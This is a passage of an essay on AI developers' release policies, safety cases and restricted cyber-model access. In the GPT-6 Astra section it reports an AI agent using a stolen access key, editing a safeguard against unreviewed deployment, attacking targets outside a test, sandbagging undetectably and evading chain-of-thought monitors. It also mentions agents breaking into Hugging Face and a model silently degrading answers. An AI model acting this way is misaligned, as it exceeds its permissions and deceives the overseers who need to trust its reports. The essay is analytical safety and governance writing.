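If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the model could cause severe harm in the proposed release, match each one with safeguards, and give evidence of how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different terms, such as a smaller group of users. (It may accept weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model without them, on certain conditions.)

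The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can overrule the advisory group or decide without it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies differ

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace.

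The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI could automate AI research make a strong argument that even a hostile government couldn't use the model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone, but it promises to delay such a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

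Anthropic has also dropped fixed lists of required controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid". It now asks for a convincing argument about risk, without specifying how the developer should make it. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and its riskier internal ones, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. OpenAI ties its reports to particular releases. Anthropic's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

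At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

Google DeepMind's framework is closer to OpenAI's. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and the safety case reviews that Google carries out before releasing a model that reaches one. Google also reviews large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Unlike OpenAI, Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked"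 levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written them. A test score only shows what a model did on a test, so a developer writing a safety case has to explain why that result means people will be safe.

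The author starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not make a catastrophic cyberattack significantly more likely", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. OpenAI's Safeguards Report has much of this structure. OpenAI considers two main sources of severe harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend). For a malicious user, the company can argue that the model won't give dangerous help, that monitors will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't act by itself, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring will stop it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. The company must have at least one of these arguments for each plausible known route to severe harm.

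A developer will usually want several safeguards on each route, and the case then depends on whether they fail together. The chance that a harmful request gets past both refusal training and a monitor is

P(refusal fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that refusal failed).

Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, the model's refusals and a monitor, and each misses one harmful request in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets through. If the tricks that get past the refusals also get past the monitor, one in ten does. A good safety case therefore needs evidence about how the safeguards perform together, which testing each one separately doesn't provide.

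The easiest safety case for an AI model is that it is too weak to cause severe harm. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, writing that its models' limitations had made it confident they were safe to release. The argument is getting harder to make. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

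Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm, it has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't try to do harm. Both are harder to prove, and there is no agreed standard for either. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also warns that advanced systems might do much of the research behind a safety case and be able to manipulate the evidence. AI companies now write serious arguments about risk, but so far these are much less rigorous than an aviation or nuclear engineer would expect of a safety case.

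### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the threshold cautiously, acting before it had shown that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI restricted its Astra model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules. It also paused some training for two weeks after an earlier incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. According to Axios, the delay could be the first time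 a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI announced at the same time that the safeguards were now good enough for release, and released Astra two days later. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. A small group of testers got access to those capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

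#### The evidence for release

In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards that should stop many of them, but refusal alone clearly wouldn't be enough. The comparison may also overstate the improvement. For similar tests in the system card, OpenAI used prompts designed to break earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly.

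OpenAI also tested both models as coding agents by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, much as Williams and colleagues had replayed chatbot conversations. Another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

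The remaining flags were not trivial. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read messages. In another, Astra changed a safeguard that stopped it from deploying unreviewed code.

#### The evidence against release

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, lists this among the most important facts about the launch. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra's reasoning was often shorter and contained less evidence of misbehaviour. Astra could also control what it wrote there far better than earlier models could. When OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded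 61% of the time in passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most worrying test for a policy built on capability thresholds was on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra and an earlier model to sandbag covertly on questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly every case from the earlier model but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There was no sign that Astra had sandbagged without being told to, but a company that can't detect sandbagging has less reason to trust a low score.

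Monitors with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning usually caught serious sabotage, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company decided to release Astra because its other tests showed better behaviour overall.

Lower monitorability also weakens some of that other evidence. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the coding simulation by examining the model's chain of thought, so the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. Astra had 47% as many serious flags as its predecessor. But if the monitor caught 47% as large a share of misbehaviour in Astra as in its predecessor, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

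I wouldn't expect the whole improvement to disappear in this way, because tests that looked at actions also favoured Astra.

In simulated office work with no rule about asking for confirmation, it caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 3.4% of deliberately difficult tasks, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Outside testers were cautious too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra very hard security exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more clearly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning showed awareness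 of being in a test in 41% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the card's limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

#### Whether the procedure worked

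OpenAI delayed parts of a major model's development and release, and withheld some of its functions at launch, because of a threshold it had published more than a year earlier. Advocates of preset conditions hope for this kind of outcome. The threshold was not the only cause, since the Hugging Face incident had already pushed the company to tighten its security. Axios also noted that the original timing of the release was unclear, so the length of the delay is unknown.

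The weak point was the Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, while Astra was in testing, OpenAI was still planning the revision and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It defined many of the new security requirements during those same weeks. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, but it decided much of what sufficient safeguards would require while preparing to launch, when those who argue for early promises expect judgment to be least reliable.

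It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The promise applied to a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not place Astra there until September 1, when it also judged the safeguards sufficient. Read literally, the promise therefore never required a halt, though a stricter reading would have required one from August 7.

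### Ordinary unreliability

These thresholds don't cover most of the ways a product can be unready. A chatbot could give millions of people false information, or an agent could regularly delete its users' files, without coming near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI replies that it has other safety measures for lesser harms, and that a high bar keeps attention on the worst ones. This is reasonable, and the Astra system card does report on factual errors, mental health conversations and mistakes by agents, but the framework sets no level at which such results would stop a launch. For example, with OpenAI's default rule about asking for confirmation, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant office tests, down from 7.4% for its predecessor. Readers can't tell what rate would have been too high. Google's lower tracked levels partly fill this gap, but they too apply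 only in certain domains.

### How much assurance is enough

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't set a level of assurance. OpenAI promises to choose a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't state these thresholds, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks would pass.

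The main reply is that precise requirements go out of date. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training and had to build a new test that summer. A rule that named the old test would have been useless. Anthropic had similar trouble with its first policy. It found in a 2024 review that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. It decided that it needed more flexibility. Strict rules can also distort judgment. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop work for years, its staff will be under great pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it.

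These are good reasons not to name a particular test years in advance, but weaker reasons to set no standard of success at all. For example, a developer could promise to release a model only if a skilled team, given a stated budget and several weeks, fails to get dangerous help from it using whatever methods the team chooses. That promise would still apply if the benchmarks changed, and it would be hard to reinterpret in launch week.

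### Who judges the evidence

At all three companies, the people who assess the evidence work for the company that wants to launch. OpenAI invites outside evaluators when it thinks deeper testing is warranted and suitable testers are available, but these evaluators have no vote.

Companies reply that they know their models best and that publication keeps them honest. The Astra documents give this some support. OpenAI prominently published the fall in monitorability, along with unfavourable results from outside testers, and critics can use those findings against its decision. But outsiders depended on OpenAI for access and time, and Apollo's three days were too short for a firm conclusion.

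Anthropic has gone further in its written policy. It commissions a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. It also requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may act before they have finished. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review before the board's.

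## The case for giving access to selected users first

OpenAI admitted that limiting Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers would stop some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It accepted this because the functions help attackers as well as defenders. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser helps the browser's maker repair it, but also helps a criminal break into its users' computers.

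When a model can find software flaws, advocates of selected access want defenders to have it first. If a browser's maker gets the model a few months before anyone else, it can find flaws and send out patches before attackers can use the model to look for them. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has the easier job, because he needs only one flaw that works, while the defender has to find and fix them all and then get users to install the update.

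Giving selected users access first only works if the developer is ahead of its rivals, because defenders lose their head start once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Defenders must also be able to use early access to build protection that lasts. A software patch stays in place after attackers catch up, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that is very good at manipulating people. The developer must also keep the model on its own servers so that it can enforce its conditions.

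### Three degrees of restriction

The general name for this strategy is differential access. A developer can promote access, manage it, or deny it by default.

Promoting access suits low-risk capabilities. The developer makes them as widely available as it can, sometimes by releasing model weights openly, and may help important defenders adopt them. For example, it could subsidise start-ups that build security tools for power and water companies.

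Under managed access, a developer checks who its users are and gives priority to those whose work protects many other people, such as software suppliers. This approach suits capabilities of medium or fairly high risk. For example, independent security researchers might get help writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but only through monitored accounts.

Under a deny-by-default approach, only a small, carefully vetted group gets the capability. In an extreme version, only the developer or a government can use the model, and they use it to run simulated attacks on behalf of hospitals and utilities that have no access themselves.

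Whether to give selected users access first depends on how dangerous the capability is and who the defenders are. A rural water company may be vital to its customers but have no security staff. It has a strong claim to protection, but might not be able to keep a dangerous model secure. Restricting access is also risky because attackers may steal the model, or use an open-weight one that is only slightly weaker, while most defenders have nothing comparable.

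### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers.

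The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The video software FFmpeg had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

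Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks that the policy does cover to be low. The company made one of the most cautious release decisions of the year by using its own judgment after seeing what the model could do. This is awkward for people who want every condition fixed in advance, because an early list of dangers can omit the one that turns up. But it should also worry anyone who relies on a company's good judgment, since the policy would have allowed Anthropic to release the model generally.

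Anthropic gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

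In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI was already reporting similar abilities in Astra by August.

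### What the partners found and fixed

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

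Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

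The security expert Bruce Schneier found these figures suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence favours Anthropic on that last point, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks.

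His complaint about verification is stronger. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and it pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and couldn't reconcile the listed items with the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. The total may still be right, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, but outsiders have to take part of the result on trust.

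The large partners, which can repair their own code, clearly gained a great deal from getting access first. The benefit to open-source software is less certain. Finding a flaw gives no protection against attackers with a similar model until someone patches it, so the value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can make repairs.

### The leak on launch day

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, but it still had access about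 two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

This is the obvious objection to selected access. Anthropic had vetted its partners, but the weak point was a supplier's computer system, and its monitoring apparently failed to catch the intruders for two weeks. Leaks also become more likely as the group grows. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with 50 organisations, and about 87% with 200. (The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody has published a real rate.)

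The best reply is that the intruders could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew about them. It is also less dangerous for a few intruders to have the model than for everyone to have it, though that matters much less if one of them works for a hostile intelligence service.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and some other approved users. (A US government order later took both offline for a time.)

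Separate programs called classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for dangerous subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 either refuses it or passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Mythos 5 lacks some of these restrictions. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from both models for 30 days to help detect misuse.

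A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. The safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Anthropic largely dropped the second requirement for Fable 5. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and might also block some legitimate security work.

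Some evidence suggests that the blocking worked. Claims Journal reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to get around the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats all of them. They may still have found narrower ones. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that requests went to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That is a small inconvenience for most customers, but the figure covers all users, and a security team would see far more of these interruptions.

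A company that restricts access for safety can easily add restrictions that serve its business. Anthropic initially made Fable 5 give worse answers, without telling users, when they asked for help building advanced AI. Developers and researchers were furious, and the company soon made the system refuse or switch models openly instead. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called the split between a restricted and a public model reasonable but objected to limits on work that might compete with Anthropic's own.

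### How trusted access works

A request for a working exploit can look exactly the same whether it comes from an authorised tester or a thief, so a classifier that reads only the request has to block both or help both. Checking the user's identity and purpose gives the developer more to go on. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who want this kind of help is malicious, and that the checks turn away 95% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones. The malicious share of those admitted is then

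(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,600. The real numbers are unknown, and a skilled spy is much more likely than an ordinary criminal to pass, so developers also limit and monitor what approved users do.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules the company has used since October 2026. Glasswing members moved into the highest of three tiers.

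| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

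An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability, and the organisation must declare that it meets requirements such as background checks and company-controlled devices. Access covers work on the organisation's own systems, and the organisation needs separate approval to serve clients. Every tier bans mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage.

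Once users have access, Anthropic keeps records of their activity by default to look for misuse. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can limit or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

OpenAI's system grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, through which it gave vetted security researchers and organisations models with fewer guardrails. In May 2026 it made this part of Daybreak, a larger cybersecurity programme, and in August it split access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates.

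Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests for cyber misuse, but the model itself can still refuse, so Blue makes little difference to the most dangerous work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is therefore useful mainly for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

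By late November, OpenAI had only partly carried out its plan to extend Astra's restricted functions to more defenders through Blue. Under OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak, Blue users get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has approval for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself, and individuals can't apply for Red.

In May, CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described OpenAI's approach as more open than Anthropic's. By the end of the year, this was no longer true for independent researchers. They could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's lowest tier but could not get OpenAI's strongest model with reduced cyber safeguards.

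### Who is left out, and who chooses

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 members. A small hospital has little chance of joining such a group, and criminals may well attack the hospital first because its defences are poor.

Many small organisations benefit indirectly, because they run software that the large partners have repaired. Anthropic also offers the model's results to people who don't have direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic is helping security companies build similar products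 and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

This is a promising reply, because a hospital needs the patch much more than it needs the model. But someone at the hospital still has to install the patch, and Claude Security is available only to Anthropic's enterprise customers. The method also depends on customers scanning only code they own, since a list of flaws in somebody else's program would help an attacker.

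The developer's power to choose is harder to defend. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to wait for a tool that could greatly improve such products. Axios also notes that selective access lets the AI companies make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

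Both companies have since made the choice less arbitrary. Anthropic publishes its requirements for applicants, and OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. But the companies still judge the applications, and a rejected firm has no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent third party might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Researchers proposed a similar body, a neutral release board, in 2021. Involving the US government in reviews for the highest tier adds a second judge, but foreign applicants may not regard it as neutral.

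### Safety, computing capacity and commercial advantage

A developer may also restrict a model for reasons unrelated to safety, either because it doesn't have enough computers to run the model or because scarcity is good for business. The Decoder's *"Massive growth" is pushing Google's AI infrastructure to its limits* reported that when users complained about the tight limits on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google product manager answered that the model took "a boat load of compute" to run.

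The details of a restriction often reveal its purpose. A company that is short of computing power will cap how much people use the model, and should relax the cap when it gets more machines. A company that wants to prevent misuse will care more about who the users are and what they do. By this test, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5 looks like a safety measure. Fable 5 is the same underlying model at the same price, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why only Fable 5 was released to the public. Commercial motives are harder to exclude, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and withholding a model as too dangerous to release is very good publicity.

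Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a less clear case. Google announced it on October 28, 2026, and first offered it to some of the defenders in its Fairwind Program. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) had introduced that program in September for governments and trusted partners. Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) describes strict conditions for access: applicants undergo a background check, only their internal security teams may use the model, and Google requires logging and forbids sharing access. Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (2026) reported that Google was still testing the safeguards, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* added that the model was in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing.

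*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, ending a restriction that had lasted 13 days. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took slightly longer than that to patch on average, so defenders can't have repaired very much before everyone else got access. The delay makes more sense as extra time for testing the safeguards.

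After that date, Google's limits looked more like a way to manage demand. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month and that Google's search product had daily usage limits. Neither the subscription requirement nor the daily limits would do much to stop a serious attacker.

### Whether staging is still needed when safeguards are strong

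Sceptics argue that a restricted first stage adds little if the developer has already measured the model's dangerous abilities with a margin for error, made the safeguards hard to break, and set up good monitoring. This is especially plausible for a model only slightly stronger than those already on sale. A stage limited to vetted defenders keeps attackers out, so it tests the safeguards poorly unless the developer asks the defenders to attack them.

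The argument is sound, but few developers can rely on it yet. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview, and OpenAI added new safeguards to Astra in the weeks before its launch. While safeguards are this new, releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage if they fail.

Selected access would be useful even if safeguards worked perfectly. A safeguard that blocks all requests for exploits denies them to defenders as well as attackers, and it has no effect on a rival's model that lacks such a safeguard. Defenders who expect to face that model need time with an equally capable one before the rival's becomes available.

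## The case for wide release: whom does withholding delay?

People who favour wide release think restrictions often delay those who follow the rules and have few alternatives, while the most capable attackers get similar models another way. For example, a small hospital that can't join a programme like Project Glasswing has to wait for the strongest security models, but a foreign intelligence service may not, because it can try to steal a comparable model or build its own.

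Advocates of wide release argue that a release is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to the harm people can already do, and that restricting access delays only people who have no substitute. They conclude that developers should usually make models available to everyone, and many also want developers to publish the weights.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the first part its standard form. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase misuse beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds almost no marginal risk, however alarming the facts are.

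To estimate the marginal risk of a particular kind of misuse, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Describe the attacker, his resources and what he would do with the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

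Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could retrain open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and such images had already harmed people.

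The judgment about software flaws has held up poorly. It depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers and on stronger models not greatly changing the balance between them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. But disclosures are not attacks, and Lambert's best guess was that more people were now working to patch the internet.

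Another limit of the method, unrelated to its age, is that many small increases in risk can add up. OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss in August 2025, partly because other open models were already about as capable. That reasoning has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about the last version of GPT-2, except that here each increase may come from a different developer. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

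### What people gain from open weights

Some of the benefits go to people no AI company is trying to serve. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Open weights also let people other than the original developer decide how a model should behave.

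Defenders sometimes need a model that no company can switch off or restrict. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the models refused because the records of the break-in contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. This also kept the evidence from reaching any outside AI company.

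It is a good example of a restriction that hindered a defender, but there are remedies other than publishing weights. Commey suggests that AI companies could offer identified emergency responders a mode with fewer refusals, or that responders could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own systems.

Wide release also helps some people much more than others. Moonshot, another Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3, and few hospitals have that many. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about poorer countries, where people may lack the computing power, data and expertise to use a model that is legally free.

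### The case against publishing weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the best-known opposing argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that open publication has been good for most software, because outsiders find bugs, maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. But they expect publishing very capable models to favour attackers more, because flaws in a model take a lot of work to find and often have no simple fix. Even if the developer produces a safer version, it can't make anyone switch, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

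Seger and colleagues think some models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", because the developer can't recall the weights and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards or add dangerous abilities. They would rather provide the same benefits through staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and giving more people a say in how companies govern AI.

Both camps agree that publication is irreversible, but they disagree about who gains more from it. The answer depends partly on who would have had the capability anyway.

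### Commey's model of delay

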